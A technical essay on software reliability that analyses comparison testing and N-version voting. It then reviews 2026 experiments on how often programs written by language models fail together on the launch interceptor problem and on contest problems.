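Brilliant and Knight calculated how many random tests it takes, on average, to find the fault in version A. They assumed that testers repair each fault as soon as they find it and introduce no new ones. Let

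- *a* be the probability that a test exposes A's fault at once, because A fails alone or both versions fail differently,
- *b* be the probability that only B fails, and
- *c* be the probability that both fail identically.

Testing is always in one of three states. In state 1, the testers have found neither fault. In state 2, they have found and repaired B's fault but not found A's. In state 3, they have found A's fault and the search is over. The model is a Markov chain, so the probability of each move depends only on the current state.

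| Current state | Stay in the same state | Move to state 2 | Move to state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: neither fault found | 1 − *a* − *b* | *b* | *a* |
| 2: only B's fault found | 1 − *a* − *c* | – | *a* + *c* |

In state 1, comparing the outputs of A and B doesn't reveal the inputs on which both fail identically. After the testers repair B, the same inputs reveal the fault in A. For example, on the list −7, B now returns −7 while A still returns 0.

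Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the expected numbers of further tests from states 1 and 2. In state 2, each test finds A's fault with probability *a* + *c*, so *m*₂ = 1/(*a* + *c*). In state 1, the testers run one test, after which they are still in state 1 with probability 1 − *a* − *b* or in state 2 with probability *b*:

*m*₁ = 1 + (1 − *a* − *b*)*m*₁ + *b* *m*₂.

Solving for *m*₁ gives

*m*₁ = (*a* + *b* + *c*) / [(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)].

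The sum *a* + *c* is the probability *p* that A fails at all, so the result can also take the form

*m*₁ = (1/*p*) × [1 + *c*/(*a* + *b*)].

With an oracle, the testers would need 1/*p* tests on average. The expression in square brackets is the factor by which comparison lengthens the search. It depends on how common identical failures are relative to disagreements.

Suppose the failure regions of the two faults, the sets of inputs on which they cause failure, partly overlap. In every 10,000 inputs, A fails alone on 3, B fails alone on 4, both fail differently on 1 and both fail identically on 6. A fails on 10 inputs, so an oracle would expose its fault after 1,000 tests on average. The versions disagree on 8 inputs, so the first disagreement takes 1,250 tests on average. Half of the time it exposes A's fault. Otherwise it exposes only B's, and the testers need another 1,000 tests on average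 to find A's. Finding A's fault therefore takes 1,750 tests on average, or 1 + 6/8 times as many as with an oracle.

Now suppose that the failure regions match completely, so that A and B fail on the same 10 inputs in every 10,000, always with the same wrong output. Both *a* and *b* are then zero. The versions never disagree, so the testers stay in state 1 forever, although an oracle would still find the fault after 1,000 tests on average.

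Real versions often have several faults. If *n* faults in B can each produce the same wrong outputs as A's fault, the model needs one state for each set of those faults that the testers may have repaired, plus a final state. The model works the same way, but with ten such faults it has 1,025 states.

### The overlap ratio

The three probabilities are rarely known in practice, so Brilliant and Knight summarised them in an overlap ratio, *r* = *c*/*p*, the share of A's failures that B hides by failing identically. They considered two cases. If B fails alone as often as A does (*b* = *a*), the search takes (2 − *r*)/(2 − 2*r*) times as long as with an oracle. In the worst case, B never fails alone, so testers have no chance to repair B before finding A, and the search takes 1/(1 − *r*) times as long.

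| Overlap ratio | Factor if *b* = *a* | Factor in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 0.98 | 25.5 | 50 |
| 1 | never found | never found |

The time needed to find a fault varies widely around these averages, so a tester may want to know how many tests give a 95% chance of finding it. For a fault that causes one failure in a million inputs, testing with an oracle requires about 3 million tests. Comparison requires about 6 million in the worst case if the overlap ratio is 0.5, and about 150 million if it is 0.98. These increases over testing with an oracle are almost exactly proportional to those in the averages.

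Brilliant and Knight concluded that comparing programs' outputs finds faults almost as well as an oracle unless the overlap ratio is very close to one. Their table of results supports this if extra tests are easy to run. A tenfold increase in the number of tests may be acceptable when a computer can run them unattended, but not when each test ties up expensive equipment.

The ratio can also be too pessimistic, as the missing 180-degree case from the Knight–Leveson experiment shows. One version with this omission failed on 231 test cases in a million, including all 37 on which a second version failed. If their wrong outputs always matched on those 37, the second version's fault would have an overlap ratio of 1, because it would never cause a disagreement by itself. But the first version fails alone on the other 194 cases. Once testers notice one of these failures and fully repair the omission,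 the two versions will disagree on the 37 cases. Finding the second version's fault this way takes about 32,000 tests on average, compared with 27,000 with an oracle.

Brilliant and Knight first thought comparison testing would be dangerous for critical software because the experiment had produced so many coincident failures. They changed their minds after looking at the individual faults. Pairs of faults that always caused identical failures were very rare. Much more often, two faults caused identical failures on some inputs and separate failures on others.

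The counts of coincident failures also limit how many failures comparison could have missed. For a recorded failure chosen at random, another of the 27 versions chosen at random had less than a 2% chance of failing on the same case, so comparing the two outputs would have revealed at least 98% of failures on average. Comparison would have worked less well for some pairs, such as versions 8 and 20. Adding more versions reduces this problem, because a failure stays hidden only if every version gives the same wrong output. The 27 versions never all failed on the same case, so comparing all of them would have revealed every recorded failure.

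Brilliant, Knight and Ammann (1990) extended this work in *On the performance of software testing using multiple versions*. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes a separate experiment that used NASA's twenty programs in the early stages of testing. Comparing the versions' outputs considerably improved the chance of detecting failures if those failures were not too strongly correlated, and sometimes helped even when the correlation was fairly high.

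### Why agreement becomes weaker evidence

In 1986, Francesca Saglietti and Wolfgang Ehrenberger analysed how much confidence comparison testing can give. They assumed that two versions are less likely to fail identically than to disagree, and presented data to support this. If the assumption holds, testers who see few disagreements can infer that identical failures are even rarer.

Brilliant and Knight agreed that this assumption is probably true when testing begins. But testers repair the faults that cause disagreements and leave those that cause only identical failures. If they continued until the versions never disagreed, the assumption would be false for any pair that still had identical failures.

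Suppose A fails alone on 990 inputs in a million, and B fails alone on another 990. On 10 more inputs, both fail identically because each program has another fault, and these two faults are triggered by exactly the same inputs. The table shows how these failure counts change as testers repair the faults that cause disagreements.

| Separate failures removed | Disagreements per million | A's failures per million | A's failures where B agrees |
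|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,980 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 90% | 198 | 109 | 10 |
| All | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Testing makes version A a hundred times more reliable, but it also makes agreement with B less informative. Before testing, learning that B agrees reduces the chance that A is wrong from 1,000 in a million to about 10. After testing has removed 90% of the separate failures, agreement reduces the chance from 109 in a million to about 10. Once all the separate failures are gone, agreement makes no difference, because B agrees with A on every input, including those on which both are wrong.

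A long run without disagreements cannot rule out a shared fault. Suppose engineers think there is a 1% chance that two versions share a fault that makes them give the same wrong answer on one input in a thousand. Two versions with only this fault would agree on all of a million tests, as would two versions with no faults, so the engineers would have no reason to lower their 1% estimate after seeing a million agreements.

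Ammann, Brilliant and Knight, in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, studied this limit for life testing, in which engineers estimate reliability from a long trial run. They found that engineers may still be able to set a very low bound on the failure probability when some failures go undetected, but may not reach the confidence they want in that bound, no matter how long the trial lasts. Greater confidence requires very strong assumptions about how well the trial detects errors, and practical systems are unlikely to meet them.

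### How shared tests make versions more alike

Even with a perfect oracle, testing two versions on the same inputs can make their remaining failures more dependent. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* adds testing to Eckhardt and Lee's model. Popov and Littlewood treat versions and test suites as random draws from all those that might be written. They write ξ(x, t) for the probability that a random version still fails on input x after its programmer has repaired every fault that suite t exposes. Its average over all suites, ζ(x), is never greater than the original difficulty, θ(x).

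If each version has its own separately drawn suite, both still fail on x with probability ζ(x)². If they share one suite, the probability is

P(both fail on x) = ζ(x)² + Var(ξ(x, T)),

where T is the randomly drawn suite and the variance measures how much suites differ in their effect on x.

Suppose 20% of untested versions fail on x, and half of the possible test suites expose the fault responsible. On average, 10% of versions still fail on x after testing. If two versions are tested with separate suites, both fail on x with probability 0.1² = 0.01. If they share a suite, it misses the fault half the time, so both fail with probability ½ × 0.2² = 0.02. The shared suite has the same effect as the project manager's clarification in the earlier example, which reached either both teams or neither.

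Separate suites are not always better. If suites are expensive to write but cheap to run, a project can write two and run both on each version. This makes the versions more alike, but each goes through twice as many tests, and a pair is more reliable than if each version had gone through only one suite. If running tests is the main expense, a separate suite for each version makes more sense. With versions from two different development methods, the extra term is a covariance, which could be negative. A shared suite might then make joint failures rarer than separate suites would, although Popov and Littlewood did not know what conditions would cause this.

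Comparison testing always uses a shared suite, since both versions must receive the same input. Popov and Littlewood bound its effect by considering two extremes. If coincident failures are never identical, comparison works as well as a perfect oracle. If they are always identical, comparison exposes only inputs on which one version fails and the other is correct. In that case, they conclude, testing improves the individual versions but not a system that fails only when both fail. In the table above, both versions fail on the same 10 inputs in a million throughout. The second version initially reduces failures by a factor of 100, but by the end it no longer reduces them.

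That conclusion is too pessimistic if the same fault causes both separate and identical failures. In the 180-degree example, one version's separate failures would lead testers to the omission, and repairing it would also remove that version's failures on the 37 shared cases. At least one version would then be correct on those cases, so the pair would improve. Testing leaves the pair no better only if the shared failures come from faults that the disagreements never lead testers to repair.

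### How the number of possible outputs matters

Two wrong programs can agree by chance, especially if there are few possible outputs. If the answer must be yes or no, any two wrong answers match. If the answer is a long list of numbers, an accidental match is much less likely.

David McAllister, Chien-En Sun and Mladen Vouk analyse this effect in a paper reproduced in *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*. Suppose there are *k* possible outputs and each version is right with probability *s*. When a version is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of the *k* − 1 wrong outputs. If the versions are also independent, two wrong outputs match with probability 1/(*k* − 1), and the probability that two agreeing versions are right is

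P(right if they agree) = *s*² / [*s*² + (1 − *s*)²/(*k* − 1)].

| Possible outputs | Each version right 60% of the time | Each version right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 98.8% |
| 11 | 95.7% | 99.88% |
| 101 | 99.6% | 99.99% |

When many outputs are possible, agreement between two rather unreliable programs can be strong evidence that their output is correct, provided the assumptions hold. McAllister and colleagues prove that as the number of versions grows, an output that a majority agree on becomes almost certain to be right only if each version's probability of being right is greater than 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of possible outputs. Each version therefore has to be right more than half of the time when there are two possible outputs, but only slightly more than 9% of the time when there are 11, because the correct output is still more common than any particular wrong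 one.

A majority vote loses some of this advantage. Suppose there are three possible outputs, and of 11 versions, five give the correct one and three give each of the others. No output gets the six votes needed for a majority. McAllister and colleagues propose choosing the most common output instead and breaking ties at random. They recommend random tie-breaking only where a wrong answer does no more harm than no answer, so it would be a poor choice for a system that can shut down safely.

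Assuming that all wrong outputs are equally likely is optimistic. Suppose there are 100 possible wrong outputs, but half of all failures produce a zero and the rest are spread evenly over the other 99. Two independent wrong outputs then match about 25% of the time instead of 1%. Programs often return zero or an empty list when something goes wrong, just as A and B both returned 0 on the list −7. A larger range of outputs also gives little protection if two programmers misunderstand the problem in the same way, because both programs may calculate the same wrong answer.

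Testers can make accidental agreement less likely by comparing more than the final output. In the launch interceptor problem, two versions that produce the same wrong launch decision may differ in some of the other 240 values, which shows that at least one version is wrong.

### Checking a program from the inside

Intermediate results can't always be compared, because versions that work differently may have none in common. A self-check avoids this problem by testing whether a single program's calculations make sense. For example, the smallest circle around three points must have a radius of at least half the greatest distance between any two of them. A program can check this regardless of how other versions find the circle.

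*The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall, 1990) compared self-checks with voting. Each of 24 programmers first designed checks using only the specification and then added checks to an existing program. The researchers ran the modified programs to see which errors the checks detected.

The checks revealed faults that voting among 28 versions had not revealed on a million random inputs. The researchers attributed this to the checks being able to examine a program's internal state, whereas voting compares only final results.

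Programmers differed greatly in how well they designed self-checks, and some potentially useful checks missed errors because they were in the wrong place in the program. Checks based on the specification alone were generally less effective than specification-based and code-based checks together. Many checks also reported errors that did not exist. During testing, somebody has to spend time investigating a false alarm, but in service it could make a system reject a correct result.

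## Repeating the experiment with programs written by language models

In June 2026, Ron and colleagues repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with coding agents instead of students. They kept the launch interceptor specification, the 200-case acceptance test and the million random test cases, and again counted a failure whenever any of the 241 output values was wrong. They used the same statistic, which had given z = 100.51 for the students' versions.

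### How the agents wrote 48 versions

The study used five agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and OpenCode. They ran 23 models between them, and each model wrote one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust, which makes 69 combinations of agent, model and language. The agents received the specification, 15 sample cases with correct outputs, the function that compares numbers to six digits, and a short prompt describing the task and the input and output formats. The prompt did not suggest any algorithm.

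Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance test. Another 12 did not produce the required program, five produced programs that crashed immediately, and four produced programs that gave a wrong output. All six Cursor programs passed, but only 10 of OpenCode's 18 did. Python had the highest pass rate, with 18 of 23, and Pascal the lowest, with 13 of 23. Derek Jones notes on his blog, Shape of Code, that the agents had no chance to repair a rejected program.

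The experiment used a new oracle, a Python program that Ron and colleagues wrote and checked with 82 unit tests. Since 27 of the versions matched it on all million test cases, any mistake in it that affected those cases must also be in all 27. The experiment also drew its test cases uniformly from the whole range of possible inputs, whereas Knight and Leveson had used a distribution that engineers considered realistic, so failures per million cannot be compared directly between the two experiments.

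### The same 419 inputs in every language

Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 predicted if the versions failed independently. Ron and colleagues also applied the test to each language separately.

| Group | Versions | Predicted coincident failures | Observed | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 115.36 | 429 | 29.20 |
| Python | 18 | 23.97 | 419 | 80.69 |
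| Rust | 17 | 4.91 | 419 | 186.93 |
| Pascal | 13 | 2.70 | 419 | 253.30 |

The number 419 appears three times because the inputs are the same. The paper does not list how often each version failed, but the counts can be calculated from its totals, averages and correlations. The counts below reproduce every prediction in the table above, as well as the paper's averages for single versions and voted units.

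| Number of versions | Failures of each | Inputs on which they fail |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0 | none |
| 16 | 419 | the same 419 |
| 1 | 969 | those 419 and 550 others |
| 1 | 10,469 | those 419 and 10,050 others |
| 1 | 435 | inputs on which no other version fails |
| 2 | 10 | the same 10 |

So 18 versions fail together on 419 inputs, and another two fail together on 10.

A post on Shape of Code gives slightly different counts of coincident failures, with 426 for Pascal and 424 each for Python and Rust. In a later post there, Jones reports that 14 of 59 model-written programs had 421 wrong outputs each. These figures also suggest that one large group of programs had the same failures, but they don't exactly match the paper's figures, and neither post explains the difference.

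The number of inputs on which at least two of the agents' versions fail is 3.7 times what independence predicts, compared with about ten times for the students' versions. This makes the agents' versions look closer to independence than they are, because an input counts once whether two versions fail on it or all 18. Counting every pair of versions that fails on each input gives about 64,000 failing pairs over the million cases, from the 153 possible pairs of versions. That is roughly 550 times as many as independence predicts, while the corresponding factor for the students' versions was about 36.

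It also explains why z is lowest for the whole group. Combining the languages creates many more pairs that could fail together by chance, so the predicted count rises from a few cases to 115. The observed count rises only from 419 to 429, because the versions in all three languages fail on the same inputs.

Changing the language did not help. By the counts above, 48 of the 367 pairs in the same language (13%) share the 419 failures, as do 105 of the 761 pairs in different languages (14%). Changing the agent may have helped a little. The two versions failed on exactly the same inputs in 15% of pairs from the same agent and 10% of pairs from different agents. But each model ran under only one agent, so the experiment cannot separate the agent's effect from the model's.

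Ron and colleagues present these overlaps more starkly because they calculate correlations only for pairs in which both versions failed at least once. Of the 146 such pairs in different languages, 81 (55%) match exactly. This percentage describes how faulty versions relate to one another, but a voting system may also include versions with no observed failures, so the lower percentages are more useful for judging it.

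### The wrong circle and the ambiguous angle

Conditions 9 and 14 caused most of the failures. Both depend on whether three points, separated by gaps in the list, fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them.

The two circles can differ greatly in size. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost on a line. A circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) contains all of them, but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but the faulty program reports that they don't.

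The faulty Rust versions failed on no other conditions, so this mistake probably caused all 419 of their failures and the failures of the Pascal and Python versions on the same inputs. It is less clear why the Rust versions had no failures on condition 2, which needs the same circle for consecutive points. Other triples may have masked the mistake there, since a case usually contains more triples of consecutive points than triples separated by gaps, and a single triple that really does not fit makes the whole condition true.

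Conditions 3 and 10 caused a different kind of failure. They concern how far the angle between three points is from a straight line, and the specification leaves open which of the two angles at the middle point to measure. In exact arithmetic the choice doesn't matter, because the two angles add up to a full turn. But comparing to six significant digits is more precise for small numbers than for large ones, so the choice can change the result.

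Suppose the condition holds if the smaller angle is below 0.5 radians, and the angle is 0.499997. Rounded to six significant digits, the angle is still below the limit, so the condition holds. A program that measures the larger angle compares 5.783188 with a limit of 5.783185. Both round to 5.78319, so the program finds no difference and reports that the condition does not hold.

Versions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the larger angle, while the oracle measured the smaller one. Ron and colleagues counted the resulting disagreements as failures, although the specification allows either reading. If their oracle had measured the larger angle, they would have counted these versions as correct and others as wrong.

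They conclude that most of the errors come from weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits the angle error but not the circle error. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and nothing in that requirement suggests a circle through the points. The rarer faults were also ordinary mistakes, such as measuring the distance to a line segment when the specification requires the distance to the whole line.

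Jones asks on Shape of Code whether fixing a few mistakes would remove the correlation between the programs' failures. The counts above allow a rough answer. Suppose a repair removes the 419 shared failures and changes nothing else. Independence then predicts about 10.4 coincident failures, and 10 remain, so the Knight–Leveson test would not reject independence. But all ten come from two versions that fail on exactly the same inputs, which would almost never happen by chance, so passing the test would not show that every pair of versions fails independently.

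### Why voting removed two thirds of the failures

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible three-version units from the 48 versions. On average, a single version failed on 387 of the million cases, and a unit failed on 131. About 68% of the units never failed, compared with 56% of the single versions.

The 419 shared inputs account for nearly all of the units' failures. A unit fails on them if it contains at least two of the 18 versions with the circle fault. Exactly two such versions appear in 4,590 units (153 possible pairs times 30 choices for the third version), and three appear in another 816. These 5,406 units are 31% of the total, so the average unit fails on about 131 of the 419 inputs.

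Only 46 other units fail, and each contains both of the versions that fail on the same 10 inputs. This leaves 11,844 units without a failure, the same number as in the paper.

The next table divides the average number of failures by cause.

| Kind of failure | Single version | Three-version unit |
|---|---|---|
| On the 419 shared inputs | 157.1 | 131.0 |
| On the 10 inputs shared by two versions | 0.4 | 0.03 |
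| By one version only | 229.9 | 0 |
| Total | 387.4 | 131.0 |

Voting removed every failure that occurred in only one version, but just a sixth of the failures on the 419 shared inputs. If the 48 versions had failed independently at the same rates, a unit would have failed on about 0.3 cases in a million, and voting would have reduced failures by a factor of about 1,250. It actually reduced them by a factor of 3, compared with 19 for the students' versions.

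Most of the improvement comes from one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The failures it shares with no other version raise the average for single versions by 209, and the vote removes all of them. Without this program, voting lowers the average only from 173 failures for a single version to 123 for a unit. The program also had only about a 12% chance of passing all 200 acceptance cases and entering the experiment, if those cases resembled the later ones.

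Larger units would reduce failures only slowly. The circle fault affects 18 of the 48 versions, less than half, so adding versions makes a correct majority more likely. But 27% of five-version units would still contain at least three versions with the fault, and five-version units would average about 111 failures.

Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Voting does protect a project that cannot identify its worst program, and no voted unit failed on more than 419 cases. They also see support for Hatton's argument that several ordinary versions can be better than one good one. They do not test this argument, because they compare three versions with an average version rather than a good one. None of the 11 Codex versions failed on any test, so each did at least as well as any voted unit. Nobody knew this before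 the million tests, but a project could spend the money for two extra versions on finding a better one.

The experiment also uses a single, unusual problem. Its specification has been public since 1986, along with analyses of the faults people made in it, and the models may have learned from either. Seeing a faulty solution could have led several models to the same mistake, while seeing an analysis could have helped them avoid others. Each combination produced only one program, so the experiment does not show whether a second attempt by the same model would have had the same fault.

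### Two hundred and twenty-four contest problems

In July 2026, Rodrigo Pato Nogueira and three colleagues published a second study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which used 224 programming contest problems rather than one. They asked twelve models to solve each problem in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, with three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt, or about 200,000 programs across all models.

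Every problem had 10 ordinary tests and an average of about 21 edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. A model outside the study generated the inputs, and human-written solutions supplied the correct outputs. A program had to pass three basic tests to enter the analysis. About 41% of programs failed this step, 40% passed every test, and 19% passed the basic tests but failed at least one other test.

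To measure how far two programs fail together, the researchers compare their shared failures with the number expected by chance. If the programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, and each program's failures are equally likely to fall on any of the tests, the expected number of shared failures is

E = F₁F₂ / T.

For O observed shared failures, the statistic is

Z = (O − E) / √V, where V = F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / [T²(T − 1)].

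Suppose two programs each fail three of ten tests. If their failures were independent, they would share 0.9 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If they fail the same three tests, Z is (3 − 0.9)/0.7 = 3. If they share one failure, Z is 0.14, close to the 0 expected under independence, and if they share none, Z is −1.3. Unlike the Knight–Leveson statistic, Z compares programs pair by pair and allows for how often each program fails, so two poor programs do not count as dependent merely because both fail many tests.

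On ordinary tests, the average Z was 2.04, and about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. On edge cases, the average Z rose to 3.39, and the share of such pairs rose to 72%.

Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures become more alike on difficult inputs, but part of the increase in Z occurs because its maximum rises with the number of tests. Two programs that fail exactly the same tests get the maximum Z of √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests. This is 3 for 10 tests and about 4.5 for 21. If all ten ordinary tests were included in the calculation, the average Z was 68% of the maximum on ordinary tests and roughly 76% on edge cases, a much smaller increase than in the raw figures.

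### How much of the possible gain voting delivered

The researchers then formed groups of three and five programs and took a majority vote on each test. They counted a group as reliable on a problem only if the vote passed every test. By this measure, average reliability was 0.88 for single programs, 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five.

A small gain can mean that the programs fail together, or that they were already too good or too poor for voting to help much. The study therefore divides the gain by the gain that independence would have allowed:

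realised share = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability under independence − average reliability of its members).

Three programs that each fail one of ten tests have an average reliability of 0, because none is fully correct. If their failures were independent, a majority would pass any one test with probability 0.972 and all ten with probability 0.972¹⁰, or about 0.75. If two of the programs fail the same test, the vote fails it too and achieves none of the possible gain, but if all three fail different tests, the vote passes everything and does better than independence predicts. The study adds up the actual gains and the possible gains over many such groups, then divides the first total by the second.

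Groups of three achieved 0.43 of the possible gain and groups of five achieved 0.44. Calculated from the rounded figures, the reliability of five independent programs would have been about 0.95 instead of 0.91. The difficulty function implies that separate development alone could not be expected to achieve the full gain, because the calculation treats every test as equally hard.

The figure of 0.88 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. About 68% of the programs that passed the basic tests also passed all the others, so a single program's reliability should be nearer to 0.68. The two figures might agree if the voting analysis left out the edge cases, but the paper does not say that it did. The comparisons between groups are therefore more informative than the absolute reliability figures.

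### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

A week before Ron and colleagues' paper appeared, members of a system safety mailing list discussed what to expect from model-written versions. Steve Tockey, replying to Jones, saw no reason why models trained on existing code would avoid its common defects. Martyn Thomas, also replying to Jones, thought different models might share weaknesses, as programmers with similar training do, and wanted more research before anyone relied on the method for safety. Jones argued that using different models and languages reduces the overlap, and suggested combining Chinese and American models.

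Nogueira and colleagues tested each kind of change. The table shows the share of the possible gain that voting achieved when all the programs in a group shared a model, language or prompt, and when at least one differed.

| What varies | Three programs, all the same | Three programs, mixed | Five programs, all the same | Five programs, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
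| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Changing the model has the largest effect, changing the language has a smaller one, and changing the prompt has hardly any. For all twelve models, groups of three programs realised a larger share of the possible gain when they included programs from other models than when all three came from the same model. A group counts as mixed if only one program differs from the others, so the table does not show what happens when every program comes from a different model.

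The single-model groups are nevertheless more reliable in absolute terms, at 0.94 for five programs compared with 0.91 for mixed groups. This is because more of the strong models' programs pass the basic tests, so more of the single-model groups come from these models.

Shared failures follow the same order. On ordinary tests, using different models lowered Z by 0.36, while changing the prompt lowered it by 0.03. On edge cases, the reduction from using different models grew to 0.78, and to 1.47 for GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model that was among the strongest in the study. Programs by a strong model fail less like those by other models, but still fail much like one another.

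The choice of models also matters. GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest average Z of any pair of models, 0.80, and groups of five programs drawn from these two realised 0.69 of the possible gain. For Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2, two weaker models, Z was 2.40. One pair of small models, Ministral 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder, had a negative realised share with five programs, meaning that voting reduced reliability.

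The most reliable pair of models did not beat the best single model. Groups combining programs from GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS had a reliability of 0.97, while a single GPT-OSS program had 0.98. A project with access to one clearly better model would have gained nothing by adding a weaker model's programs to the vote.

Textual similarity is a poor guide to whether two programs fail in the same way. On a scale where 1 means identical code, C++ programs from the same model had an average similarity of 0.76, and those from different models 0.55. Python programs differed most in their text but had the most strongly shared failures of any language. The researchers suggest that the models' Python programs rely more on ready-made library functions, which leaves fewer ways to go wrong.

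### Shared causes behind different failures

Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 partly correct programs for 15 problems. They chose problems where failures overlapped most or least, plus three in between.

Where failures overlapped most, the common cause was easy to see. One problem can be solved by direct calculation, but many programs instead repeated a step a number of times that grew with the input. These programs were right on small inputs but ran out of time on the same large ones. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none. On another problem, programs crashed on the same tests because they reserved too much memory for local data.

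Even on the problems where failures overlapped least, the causes were often related. In one such problem, a program has to decide whether matching values on a grid can be connected, which depends on their positions. The 34 faulty programs failed in 16 patterns, but most relied on overall quantities such as grid size and ignored the positions. Half of the faulty programs came from two models.

The researchers call this variety an illusion of diversity. That is too pessimistic for a voting system, which needs only a majority of correct outputs on each input. Programs that share a misconception can still outvote one another's failures if they fail on different inputs, as the students' versions with the cosine fault mostly did. The shared misconception is a better reason to distrust these programs on new inputs, where their failures may overlap more than they did in the tests. The labels are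 also a matter of judgement, since "ignoring the arrangement" could cover several distinct mistakes.

### What limits the second study

The researchers selected the 224 problems from 1,651. They removed 824 as too difficult, 342 as too easy, 255 because their reference solutions were too short, and six because they allowed several correct outputs. Models often get part of the answer right on the remaining problems, and differences between failures are easiest to study on such problems. Because of this selection, 0.44 is not an estimate for programming tasks in general. Voting would have had little to correct on the easy problems, and a correct majority would have been rare on the difficult ones.

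The problems date from 2021 or earlier, so the models may have seen solutions to them. Nogueira and colleagues argue that a memorised solution would be correct and so would not count as a shared failure, but a model could also have memorised a faulty one. They also point out that the strongest models had the least correlated failures, whereas memorising the same solutions should have made their failures the most correlated. This is better evidence, but it does not rule out memorised mistakes among the weaker models.

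The models were mostly small or old, including some with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and the researchers left out the largest ones partly because of their cost. Ron and colleagues used stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and let them run and correct their code. The programs still shared failures, so weak models cannot be the whole explanation. Newer models have since come out, but by November 2026 nobody appeared to have repeated either experiment with them. Better models might avoid the circle fault altogether, which would make the remaining failures rarer and harder to count.

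### A conflicting result on languages

A third study, by Almeida and colleagues, found a much larger benefit from changing the programming language. It shares one researcher, João Campos, with Nogueira's study. Fourteen models wrote programs in C, C++, Java and Pascal for three contest problems, and the researchers compared these with thousands of older programs written by people. They counted a pair of programs as failing only if both failed, so the results measure the benefit of adding a second program but not that of a majority vote.

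Pairs of model-written programs failed together more often than independence predicts, as in the other two studies. The researchers then removed the least reliable programs step by step and measured how the benefit of pairing changed. For one problem, this left a group of C++ programs and a group of Java programs, each with an average failure rate of 50 inputs in a million. Pairing a C++ program with a Java program reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 44,000. Pairs drawn from all the model-written programs, at the same average rate, reduced it by a factor of about 4,800. Independent failures would give a factor of 20,000, so the mixed-language pairs did better than independence predicts.

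Such large factors depend on very few failures. The problem had 5,000 tests, so a program that fails even one has a failure rate of at least 200 in a million. A group can average 50 in a million only if at least three quarters of its programs never fail, and the result then depends on whether the few faulty ones fail on the same tests. Almeida and colleagues warn that a single remaining fault can dominate the result at such low failure rates. On another problem, at an average rate of 100 in a million, C++ and Java pairs gained a factor of 349 when models wrote them and 817 when people did.

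The three studies are compatible if the effect of a language depends on which faults remain. Writing in Rust instead of Pascal may prevent mistakes in handling memory or very large numbers, but it does not help a model work out which circle to calculate. A second language can therefore help a great deal if the main faults left in a group of good programs are of the first kind.

Pairing a human-written program with a model-written one often worked better than pairing two from the same source. On the problem called Factovisors, where a program decides whether one number divides the factorial of another, mixed pairs reduced failures by a factor of 407 at an average failure rate of 10 in a million, compared with 212 for two human-written programs and 119 for two model-written ones. The human-written programs predate the general use of language models, so the advantage of mixed pairs may be smaller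 now that people write code with a model's help.

Almeida and colleagues also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 made model-written programs fail together less often on two of the three problems. For Factovisors, however, it also cut the number of usable programs from 3,723 to 1,964, and it did not change the benefit of pairing a model's program with a human one.

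On the remaining problem, which asks for the prime factors of a factorial, the models' programs failed often on nearly every test, while people's programs did much better. The researchers suspect that many of the models' programs used the right method but did not print the answer in the exact format the oracle required. An oracle that checked only the numbers might have found far fewer coincident failures.

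## What agreement among model-written programs can establish

Developers also use programs written by language models as a substitute for an oracle. Suppose a team needs tests for a programming task but has no trusted solution. It can ask a model for eight programs, run them all on an input, and record the majority output as correct without checking it. The team can then use that output to test other programs, or to reward a model in training whenever its program produces the same output.

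CodeT, an earlier method, had the model write both test inputs and expected outputs. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (Launer, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) needs only the inputs, because it compares the sampled programs' outputs with one another.

### What disagreement proves and agreement doesn't

If every input has exactly one correct output, two programs that give different outputs can't both be right. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, derive a bound from this. Let *E* be the probability that a sampled program is wrong on a random input, and *I* the probability that two separately sampled programs disagree on it, which they call incoherence. Whenever the programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and each is wrong with probability *E*. Therefore

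*I* ≤ 2*E*.

If two programs disagree on 4% of inputs, their average error rate is at least 2%. This holds whether or not the programs fail independently.

The bound gives no upper limit on the error. Programs that never disagree may all be right or may all make the same mistake. The probability that a unanimous output is wrong is

P(wrong if all agree) = P(all give the same wrong output) / [P(all give the same wrong output) + P(all are right)].

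By running the programs, a team can measure how often they all agree, but not how often the output they agree on is wrong.

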